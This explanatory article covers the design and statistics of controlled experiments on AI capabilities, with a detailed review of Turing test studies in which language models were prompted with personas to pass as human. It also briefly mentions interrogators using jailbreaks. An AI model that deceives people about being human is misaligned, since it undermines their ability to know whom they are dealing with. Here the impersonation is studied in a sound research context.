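# Preregistered Randomized Controlled Experiments on AI Capabilities: Design, Statistical Power and Comparison Conditions

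## What is a controlled experiment on an AI capability, and when is one needed?

A controlled experiment on an AI capability compares two or more conditions, or *arms*, that differ in one chosen respect, such as whether people have a chatbot to help them, and measures what people do or decide under each. In a randomized controlled experiment, researchers assign participants to arms at random. Medical researchers developed the design to test treatments, and medical journals still set the standard for reporting it with a checklist called CONSORT, which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains the 30 items of the current version. Researchers should report, among other things, when they registered the trial, what they compared the treatment with, how they chose the number of participants, and who did not know which participant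 was in which arm.

### Benchmarks and their limits

AI systems are usually tested with *benchmarks* rather than controlled experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key, which a program uses to score the system's output. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they are enough for many claims that concern only the output, such as whether a model can write a function that passes a set of software tests. Other claims depend on what a person will believe or manage to do, and no answer key exists for that. Examples include claims that a system passes for human, persuades better than an expert, or lets a novice do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

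*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes controlled experiments from other evaluations by their ability to establish causes. A benchmark does not assign people to work with or without the model, so a high score cannot show that access to the model changes how people perform. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behavior, cannot show this either. It involves people, but they look for the worst case, so the results do not estimate what happens to a typical user. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that fixed tests miss harms that build up over a long exchange between a person and a system.

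A medical study shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a health problem, written as if it were happening to them, and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arms. In three arms, participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). In the control arm, they used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

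When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario and asked them directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control arm as among people with a chatbot. On the choice of care, none of the chatbot arms differed detectably from the control arm. In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model made a correct suggestion, users often failed to include it in their final answer.

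Tests without human participants did not predict this result. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% in several cases where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of the human participants.

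The models in that study date from 2024, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems, which may be much better at drawing symptoms out of a vague user. Finding out whether they are would again require testing them with users, because a higher exam score doesn't show that they have improved at this.

### Judging experiments and uplift trials

These experiments fall into two types. In a *judging experiment*, people talk to a system or read its output, and researchers measure their verdict or any change in their opinions. The best-known example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A person, the *interrogator*, converses by text with a *witness* and decides whether the witness is a human or a machine. Language models have recently done as well as real people at being judged human, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Studies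 of chatbot persuasion are also judging experiments.

In an *uplift trial*, people carry out a task with or without an AI system, and researchers measure how well they do it. The medical study was an uplift trial, and so is the experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which concerns CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of published research. One group tries to reproduce papers with an AI coding agent and the other by hand, on identically configured machines. The second group may search the web but may not use generative AI, and must add a short code to every Google query to suppress the AI summaries.

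Participants have different roles in the two families of experiment. In a judging experiment, their judgments are the measurements, so carelessness makes the results less accurate. An uplift trial measures the participants' own performance, and its result depends heavily on what the people without the AI had to work with.

Uplift trials are still few and mostly small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The researchers discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized with at least two arms. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common subject. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies at all, for commercial or security reasons.

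The word "uplift" is somewhat misleading because it suggests an increase. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect". But the word has stuck, and it does no harm as long as readers remember that uplift can be negative, as it was for naming conditions in the medical study.

### A small example: 27 of 50

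In an invented example, a company wants to show that its chatbot passes for human. It recruits 50 people online. Each of them types with an unseen partner for five minutes and then answers "person" or "machine". The partner is always the chatbot, but the company doesn't tell them so. Twenty-seven answer "person", so the *pass rate*, the share of conversations in which the participant judges the partner human, is 54%. The company announces that people cannot tell its chatbot from a human.

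The *chance level* is the score that guessing would produce. With two answers and no preference for either, it is 50%. (In the medical study, which had five levels of care, it was 20%.) The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a statistical test checks against the data, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Here it is that the chatbot's true pass rate, over an endless run of such conversations, is exactly 50%.

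The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed, if the null hypothesis were true. If you toss a fair coin 50 times, the number of heads will be two or more away from 25 about 67% of the time. The p-value for 27 heads is therefore 0.67, and the result is not unusual for a fair coin. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. For new causal claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for less than 0.005, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field.

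The calculation that gives 0.67 assumes that the true rate is 50%, so 0.67 cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. Nor is it evidence that the rate is 50%, because the data also fit many other hypotheses, some of them better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, discuss an almost identical case, a p-value of 0.70 that many authors would misread as evidence of no effect. Training does not seem to prevent such mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this kind in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistics.

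A *confidence interval* is more informative than a single p-value because it gives the range of true values that the data do not sharply contradict, meaning those that would yield a p-value above 0.05 if tested. If interrogators take the machine for a person 27 times out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 67%. The true rate could be low enough that interrogators usually catch the machine, or high enough that they take it for a person two times in three. The "95%" means that over many sound studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, not that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

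This arithmetic depends on every assumption behind the study, including assumptions about how people behaved and how the researchers chose what to report. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all of these assumptions at once, a point textbooks tend to pass over. The company's announcement depends on them too, and they, or the step from the number to the announcement, could fail in at least five ways.

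### Five rival explanations

Perhaps the interrogators were not trying. People who earn a flat fee for an online task may answer at random, and 50 such people would give close to 25 "person" verdicts whatever the witness was like. Even if only half the participants guess, a chatbot that careful interrogators would pass just 20% of the time will have a pass rate near 35%, making it look considerably more human than it is. The figure of 27 could therefore reflect either a perfect imitation or inattentive interrogators. To tell which, the company would have to show that the same kind of interrogator can detect a bad chatbot.

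Now suppose the company answers its critics by adding a second arm in which the witnesses are real people, and interrogators judge 34 of those 50 witnesses (68%) to be human, compared with 54% for the chatbot. If computing students questioned the chatbot and retired people questioned the human witnesses, the gap might reflect how suspicious the students were rather than how the chatbot performed. A factor like this is called a *confounder* because it influences both which condition a person ends up in and the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because wealth and education lead to both more books and more dental care.

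*Random assignment* lets chance pick the arm, which breaks the link between such factors and the arms, even for factors that nobody has thought of. Bashir and colleagues point out that it works only on average, and less dependably in small samples. If 20 of 100 interrogators happen to be experts on chatbots, a random split into two arms of 50 will put 14 or more of them in one arm about 8% of the time. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* distinguishes random assignment from random sampling. Random assignment makes the arms alike but doesn't make the participants resemble the public.

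The figure of 27 may also be one of many that the company could have reported. Someone might have dropped conversations with fewer than three messages, counted only the verdicts that interrogators felt sure of, or stopped recruiting when the results looked good. Each choice sounds reasonable alone, but ten independent tests of effects that do not exist, each at the 0.05 level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

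The remedy is *preregistration*, a dated public record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis, filed before the researchers see the data. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* recommends this because the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it. A test fixed in advance is *confirmatory*, and one chosen after looking at the data is *exploratory*. Exploratory work is respectable if it is labelled as exploratory. Bean and colleagues preregistered their trial with human participants and state that they added the tests of the models alone afterwards, so readers know that the 94.9% figure was not part of the original plan.

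The company also has too little data. *Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If interrogators took the chatbot for a person 60% of the time, an experiment with 50 conversations would reach significance only about one time in four. So small a study would probably miss a difference of that size, so the company cannot conclude from a nonsignificant result that the chatbot does not differ from chance.

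Finally, 50% may be the wrong comparison, because it is the score expected from guessing, and the announcement was about human beings. Interrogators who expect a machine will sometimes reject real people. A chatbot that passes 54% of the time is doing about as well as a person if interrogators pass real people 55% of the time, but if they pass real people 80% of the time, the chatbot is easy to tell apart and the announcement is false. The company's original experiment had no human witnesses, so we don't know how often its interrogators would have passed real people.

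The same problem arises in the control arm of an uplift trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against giving one group an AI system and a structured way of working while the other group gets nothing, because the comparison then can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the structure. Bean and colleagues let their control arm search the web, as people with a worrying symptom already do. The same chatbots might well have looked helpful if those participants had been able to use only their own memory.

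## How are conversation partners assigned at random, and what did the Turing test experiments find?

The company's test in the invented example had no human witnesses, no random assignment and no evidence that the interrogators were trying. Most real Turing tests have had similar gaps. The best-known series was the Loebner Prize, in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges every year from 1990 to 2020. No program won the grand prize. Few of the other attempts in those decades were controlled experiments.

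Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, filled these gaps in a series of studies published between 2023 and 2026. They first tested many versions of a chatbot on a public website. They then repeated the test with paid participants and a preregistered plan. Finally, they had interrogators question a person and a machine at the same time, as Turing had proposed.

### A public website with 45 machines

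Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran the test as an online chat game and recruited players through social media. Software randomly matched each player with either another player or a language model. When two people were matched, it also randomly assigned the roles of interrogator and witness, while a player matched with a machine was always the interrogator. After a conversation of up to five minutes, the interrogator judged whether the witness was human. This is a *two-party* test because the interrogator questions only one witness. The time limit comes from Turing's 1950 prediction that machines would one day fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

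The researchers wanted to avoid the weaknesses of an earlier online game called *Human or Not*. It gave players only two minutes, and partners judged each other, so people spent part of that time trying to show they were human. The game also had no weak program for comparison, so it was unclear whether players were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen built 45 machine witnesses. Each combined a model (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), a setting for how varied its wording would be, and a *prompt*, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. In the most successful prompt, code-named Dragon, they told GPT-4 to play a young, blunt, slightly silly person who types in lowercase, misspells words and is bad at math. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games with this prompt and in 6% with the worst one. Human witnesses passed in 66% of 793 games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s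 included as a deliberately weak opponent, passed in 22%.

Only the choice between human and machine was purely random. Among the machines, the software more often chose those that had done well so far. It drew a random number for each machine from a distribution based on that machine's wins and losses, and the machine with the highest number played the game. This method finds a good prompt quickly, which was the purpose of the study, but it makes the prompts hard to compare. A prompt that did poorly by chance in its first games was seldom used again, so some pass rates are based on about 20 games.

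Jones and Bergen also added the machines in batches, so different interrogators played against different prompts. The interrogator was playing for the first time in 709 of Dragon's 855 games, but in only 87 of the 446 games for November, another GPT-4 prompt. Interrogators got better with practice, so Dragon had less skilled interrogators. Over all games, Dragon's pass rate was 50% and November's was 31%. Among first-time interrogators, the rates were 51% and 43%.

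### Five groups of paid participants

The researchers treated the website study as exploratory and planned a stricter one. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The software assigned each person at random to one of five groups. One served as human witnesses, and the other four questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Each person played only one game, so no interrogator could learn from an earlier one. Jones and Bergen excluded 32 people who had used the website before and 7 who ended the game before the witness had sent a message, and ended up with 100 or 101 games in each arm.

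GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received the same prompt, a lightly revised version of Dragon. GPT-4 passed in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. Human witnesses passed in 67%, significantly more often than GPT-4.

GPT-3.5's result was a surprise, because Jones and Bergen had predicted that it would do worse than GPT-4, and in the 2023 website experiment it had passed in only 4 of 28 games with the Dragon prompt. The 2024 experiment used a newer version of the model, a revised prompt and a different kind of participant. Any of these could explain the improvement, because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other.

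*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 study, adds a replication with undergraduates. The researchers gave the same prompt to a later model, GPT-4o, which passed in 77% of its games, compared with 71% for the human witnesses.

### What the software hides from the interrogator

An interrogator should judge a witness by the conversation alone, but a machine can also be identified because it is available immediately, answers too fast, or doesn't know what day it is. Medical researchers call keeping participants from learning which treatment they receive *masking*, or blinding. Jones and Bergen needed similar masking at every stage of the game, and they describe the 2024 procedure in the most detail.

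Participants entered an online lobby, where the software assigned each of them to a group, so researchers could not send the sharper participants to a particular witness and participants could not pick their partners.

The software delayed each game with a machine by the average time that the last five games with human witnesses had taken to start. Without this delay, an interrogator whose game began at once might have guessed that the partner was a machine, because only a human witness needs time to log on.

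Once the conversation began, the most obvious clue would have been speed, since a language model can write a paragraph in seconds. The software therefore held back each machine reply for a number of seconds equal to

1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × (characters in the reply) + N(0.03, 0.003) × (characters in the message received) + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

Here N(0.3, 0.03) is a random number usually close to 0.3, and Γ(2.5, 0.25) is a random number that is occasionally much larger than usual. The 1 is a minimum delay of one second. The term for the reply simulates typing time, the term for the message received simulates reading time, and the Γ term simulates thinking time. If an interrogator sends a 40-character question and the machine produces a 30-character answer, the delay is about 1 + 9 + 1.2 = 11.2 seconds plus thinking time. Typing an answer of 300 characters, the longest that the software allowed, would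 take about a minute and a half of a five-minute game. Jones and Bergen told the models to keep most messages under 30 characters.

The 2023 website used a simpler formula for reply delays, with a constant typing speed and no reading time. Even that seems to have worked, since some interrogators cited slow replies as their reason for a "human" verdict about as often for machines as for people.

The game showed a typing animation, like those in messaging apps, automatically after two to five seconds, whether the witness was a human or an AI and whatever the witness was doing. A real typing indicator would have shown human witnesses starting, stopping and starting again.

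The software also blocked pasting, so a human witness could not paste text from elsewhere, such as a chatbot's reply, and an interrogator could not paste a long trick question prepared in advance. They could still copy text by hand, but that is slow with a five-minute limit. Both sides could send only one message at a time.

A language model has no clock and no information about events after its training ends, so Jones and Bergen also supplied recent news headlines, the week's hit songs and the current time. For each game, the software gave the model a common American name and a US city, choosing the city partly by how likely people in its time zone were to be online at that hour. An interrogator who asked about the weather or the time would get a plausible answer.

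Delaying the replies removes a clue that has little to do with conversation, while supplying the news gives the model knowledge it would otherwise lack. In practice, the two purposes overlap. One interrogator was completely confident that GPT-4 was a person because it had apparently taken a while to google Addis Ababa, so the delay itself helped GPT-4 seem human. The 54% pass rate therefore applies to GPT-4 with its prompt, briefing and delays, rather than to GPT-4 simply asked to act human in an ordinary chat window.

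### Two witnesses side by side

In a *three-party* test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), released in March 2025, reports two such experiments. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), followed in May 2026 and includes a third experiment with longer conversations.

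For the first two experiments, researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. For each round, the lobby matched two participants, and the software made one the interrogator and the other the witness. It added a machine witness only after assigning these roles. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and, as Jones told UC San Diego, knew that one witness was human and the other an AI. Neither witness could see the other's conversation.

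Jones and Bergen tested six machine witnesses. Four were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a *persona*, an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told the models without the persona only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the same kind of background facts as before. The other two witnesses, GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, served as weaker comparisons.

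The software did not simply draw one of the six at random for each round. Jones and Bergen had sorted them into four groups:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona
- LLaMa with the persona
- GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without the persona
- GPT-4o and ELIZA

Over four rounds as interrogator, each participant met one machine from every group. This improves on the 2024 design, in which each interrogator judged a single witness, because an unusually suspicious or careless interrogator now affects all four groups and can't favor one of them. The grouping also explains why the two persona witnesses played about twice as many games as the others, which shared a group.

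The *win rate* is the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%. The results below cover 1,023 games.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
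| LLaMa without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times out of four. Undergraduates correctly identified each machine more often than Prolific workers did, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life.

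The clearest causal finding is that the persona helped GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its games with it and 36% without it. Interrogators in both conditions came from the same pool, and chance decided which of them met GPT-4.5 without the persona, so the persona instructions must account for most of the difference. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either population.

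The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages, roughly four from the interrogator and four replies.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A machine may be easier to identify in a longer conversation. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators could end a game early, and those who talked longer with LLaMa identified it correctly more often. But because they chose how long to talk, the difference may instead be due to careful people taking more time.

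For the third experiment, Jones and Bergen preregistered a 15-minute version in which nobody could stop early. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who each played two rounds as interrogator and two as witness, for 396 games in total. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona instead. GPT-5 won 59.3% of 150 games, LLaMa with the persona won 55.6% of 151, and ELIZA won 16.8% of 95. Interrogators still could not reliably pick out the person when they had more time.

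The fall from 75.5% for GPT-4.5 to 59.3% for GPT-5 can't show the effect of ten more minutes, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa provides a better comparison because the model and the type of persona stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 64.7% to 55.6%, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.11, even if every game is treated as independent. People also weren't randomly assigned to five or fifteen minutes. The two groups took part at different times, and people may have become better at recognizing chatbots in between. Longer conversations may help interrogators somewhat, but measuring by how much would require an experiment that randomly assigns the time limit.

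### Where random assignment breaks down

In the 2024 study, an interrogator assigned to a human witness could be matched only if one was online. If none was available after about 105 seconds, the software substituted a machine, so assignment was no longer purely random. People who took part at quiet hours were more likely to get a machine, which made time of day a possible confounder. A long wait was also a clue that the witness was a machine, though not a very useful one for people who played only once and didn't know how long a normal wait was. The distortion was probably small, but a cleaner procedure would be to send unmatched interrogators away and report how many there were.

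On the 2023 website, a similar rule caused more bias. The software stopped looking for a human partner after about 45 seconds, and people could play as often as they liked. When few others were online, a player was paired with one machine after another and came to expect a machine in the next game. After users complained, Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the interrogator's last three partners had all been machines. They think some of the bias remained.

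The three-party form avoids this problem because a round can't start until two people are present. The interrogator also can't use waiting times to identify the machine, since the person and the machine enter the conversation together. Response speed is a bigger risk, though, because an interrogator with two conversations open can see which witness answers first, so a badly tuned delay would be easier to notice than in a two-party test.

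Another difficulty is that interrogators may learn over several rounds. In the three-party experiments, two of the four machines that each interrogator met used the same persona, an introvert who used slang, so someone who had questioned one might be suspicious of the next. Jones and Bergen limited this learning by not telling participants after each round whether they had been right. The number of games an interrogator had completed was related to accuracy among the Prolific workers but not among the undergraduates. Practice clearly helped on the website, where people could play many more games.

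Finally, human witnesses do not all try equally hard to seem human. Some players on the website pretended to be an AI for fun, which made people look less human than they are. Others sat in the same room as their interrogator, who recognized them, and this had the opposite effect. Payment and course credit probably reduced such behavior in the later studies, but witnesses received them whether or not they were convincing.

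A human witness's lack of effort matters more in a three-party test, because the machine wins every round the witness loses. A bored witness who gives one-word answers can lose to a mediocre chatbot. But all the machines faced human witnesses from the same pool, so boredom should have raised ELIZA's win rate too. It can't explain why GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and ELIZA won 23%.

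The interrogators' questions were not assigned at random either, which limits the advice one can draw from these studies. In the three-party experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they typed something bizarre or used a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. These tricks may work, or, as the researchers point out, the people who think of them may simply be better at the game.

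The results for questions about human experiences suggest that such figures may be unreliable. In 2024, these questions were among the more successful approaches, with interrogators right in 75% of the games that included them, but in the three-party experiments they were among the least successful. Accusing the witness of being a machine also looked effective in 2024, with 80% accuracy, but people tend to make that accusation after they have already identified the machine. To learn which questions work, researchers would have to randomly assign interrogators to ask particular questions.

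### One witness or two?

Two-party tests are easier to run, since a game with a machine witness needs only one person. They also keep the machine's score from depending on how human another witness seems, which Jones and Bergen gave as a reason for using the form in 2024.

The disadvantage is that interrogators have to guess how common machines are. In the 2024 study, only about a quarter of the interrogators talked to a person. They were told only that their partner would be a human or an AI, and across the four arms they answered "human" about 48% of the time. Had they known that three out of four witnesses were machines, they would presumably have said "human" less often, and every pass rate would have been lower. Players on the 2023 website had the opposite bias and were too ready to suspect a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses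 is human, so even someone who would accept anyone as human has to reject one of them.

The second witness in a three-party test also lets the interrogator ask a human and the machine the same question and compare their answers. In a two-party test, the interrogator judges the witness against their own idea of how a human types.

Pass rates and win rates are therefore on different scales, and a simple model shows roughly how they relate. Suppose that an interrogator forms a separate impression of each witness. If only one of them seems human, the interrogator picks that one, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the machine seems human with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*, the machine's win rate will be

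(1 + *m* − *h*) / 2

In 2024, GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and people passed 67%, which would translate into a win rate of 43.5% for GPT-4. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, which would translate into 27.5%. When Prolific workers later judged ELIZA in a three-party test, its win rate was 27.4%. The match must be partly luck, since the participants and the year were different, but the formula seems to be in the right range. It may overestimate the win rates of machines that are good but imperfect, since judges who see two answers together can notice differences they would miss when judging each separately.

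According to the formula, a machine reaches 50% in a three-party test only if it seems human as often as real people do. In a two-party test, it can reach 50% even if it is judged human much less often than real people are, as GPT-4 was. Jones and Bergen therefore draw a stronger conclusion from the three-party test. They argue that a machine that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a human, while one that wins half its rounds against real people is indistinguishable from them.

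Older models had done poorly in three-party tests. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran a preregistered test in person and without a time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran the game Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right only about half the time in that game, so the format does not make every impostor easy to catch.

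In a smaller experiment, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 out of 10 three-party tests. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, objects that the experiment's criteria were too rigid and its data too limited to establish that the model fails. The data are indeed too limited to give a precise detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The result of Temtsin and colleagues, 36 out of 37, is much harder to dismiss because its interval starts at about 86%.

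These findings are largely compatible with GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also usually identified an older model given little instruction, picking the real person in 78% of games against GPT-4o without a persona. A newer model combined with detailed instructions on whom to play changed the result. Temtsin and colleagues offer other explanations, and criticize Jones and Bergen's time limits, prompts and online setting. The 15-minute experiment partly addresses the criticism of time limits, although 15 minutes is still a limit. The effect of testing people online remains unclear, because no arm of Jones and Bergen's experiments took place in person. Randomly assigning games to an online or face-to-face setting, with the same model and prompt in both, would separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

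Interrogators benefit from asking their own questions in either form of the test. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, a 2024 follow-up to the two-party work, people and language models read transcripts of Turing tests. Both were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, since they could not follow up on a suspicious answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiments to measure how well AI systems can pick out the human. Its AI judges are also limited to the original interrogators' questions, which in most games were small talk.

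## What does preregistration prevent, and what does it leave open?

Random assignment makes the arms comparable, but it doesn't limit what researchers do with the results. A team that assigned interrogators at random can still drop inconvenient conversations, change its measure of success, or try ten prompts and publish the best one. Preregistration is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on how much the plan specifies and whether anyone compares the finished paper with the plan.

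### What a plan should fix

A plan that promises only to "test whether our chatbot passes for human" rules out almost nothing. Suppose the company from the earlier example now wants to show that its new chatbot passes more often than last year's. A useful registration might look like this:

| What the plan fixes | The company's entry | What the company can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, with direction | The new chatbot passes more often than the old one | Present an unexpected result as a prediction |
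| Primary outcome | Share of conversations in which the interrogator answers "person" | Switch to confidence ratings if they look better |
| Sample size and stopping rule | 200 conversations per arm, with no analysis before the last one | Stop on a good day, or continue until the result is significant |
| Exclusions | Conversations in which the witness sent nothing; people who took part before | Drop conversations after seeing the verdicts |
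| Model and prompt | Dated version of each model, full text of each prompt, all settings | Change the model or reword the prompt halfway through |
| Statistical test | Two-sided comparison of the two pass rates at the 0.05 level | Try several tests and report the most favorable |
| Failure | Without a significantly higher pass rate, the company reports that it has not shown an improvement | Announce a success whatever happens |

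*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a single primary outcome, or a combined score with weights set in advance. Researchers who change the outcome after seeing the data should report both versions. They should also write down beforehand why they expect an effect and how the experiment might go wrong, for instance if participants don't use the AI they are given.

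The entry for the model needs care because companies update models without changing their names. In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen requested "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" and reported which dated versions those names stood for at the time. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends registering the exact version and the word-for-word prompt, since even small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior. Vaccaro's template is for experiments that replace human participants with AI agents, but researchers running a Turing test face the same choices about the machine witness. They have to decide, for example, how much text the model may generate before answering and what to do if it refuses to reply. They could retry, exclude the conversation or count the refusal as a failure, and each choice may give a different pass rate.

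A preregistered plan can specify how to respond to unexpected results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers state in advance that they will give the model more context if its pilot accuracy falls below 20% and use harder questions if it exceeds 90%.

### Twenty looks at the data

When an effect does not exist, a test at the 5% level still finds one about one time in twenty. The chance that twenty independent tests all avoid this error is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

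1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The company could easily reach twenty tests by analyzing all interrogators together and then each of four age groups, counting or ignoring hesitant verdicts, and keeping or dropping short conversations (5 × 2 × 2 = 20). These analyses share much of their data, so they aren't independent, and the real risk of at least one false positive is somewhere between 5% and 64%. Repeatedly checking a growing data set carries a similar risk. A researcher who tests after each twentieth of the planned data and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 25% of the time.

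The researcher doesn't need to run all these analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which someone runs a single, reasonable analysis but would have chosen another if the data had looked different. Such a person can honestly deny having searched for a result. Preregistration helps by fixing the choice of analysis before the data can influence it.

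Defensible analysis choices can change results considerably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 project by Aczel and colleagues, in which independent analysts reanalyzed data from published studies in the social and behavioral sciences. The analysts reached the same broad conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases, but their estimates closely matched the original in only 34%.

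Vaccaro tested nine language models for anchoring, an effect in which a number mentioned beforehand tends to pull people's later estimates toward it. The tests covered every combination of the nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, or 2,430 combinations in all. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of that range must be noise, since the extremes of 2,430 results will always lie far apart. The range shows how much a researcher could change the reported result by selecting a combination, but it doesn't measure how much a typical choice matters.

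### The best of ten prompts

Choosing a prompt by its score creates a similar problem. Suppose the company writes ten prompts, each with a true pass rate of 40%, and tries each one in 50 games. The observed pass rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

The highest of ten such results is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51% on average. In nearly two out of three such searches, at least one prompt will reach 50%, even though all ten have a true rate of 40%.

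If the company publishes only the winner's score, its conclusion will be wrong even if every number in its report is accurate. Another 50 games with the winning prompt would give about 40% on average, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over.

The remedy is to choose the prompt in one study and measure its pass rate in another. Machine-learning researchers similarly develop a system on one set of examples and score it on a *held-out test set* that they have not used before. In a Turing test, new interrogators take the place of the held-out examples.

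Jones and Bergen followed this approach. They took Dragon, the prompt that had scored highest on their public website, edited it to say that the model was a worker on Prolific, updated the news in it, and tested it on new recruits. Luck can't have contributed much to the website score, because the standard error over 855 games is only 1.7 points. But the researchers had developed the prompt by reading the website's transcripts and verdicts, so it may have suited the habits of those players. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time in the new experiment, so the prompt also worked on people whose conversations had not shaped it.

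### The predictions that failed

Jones and Bergen registered five predictions for the 2024 experiment, and three held up. Interrogators were at chance with GPT-4 but not with ELIZA, people passed more often than GPT-4, and GPT-4 passed more often than ELIZA.

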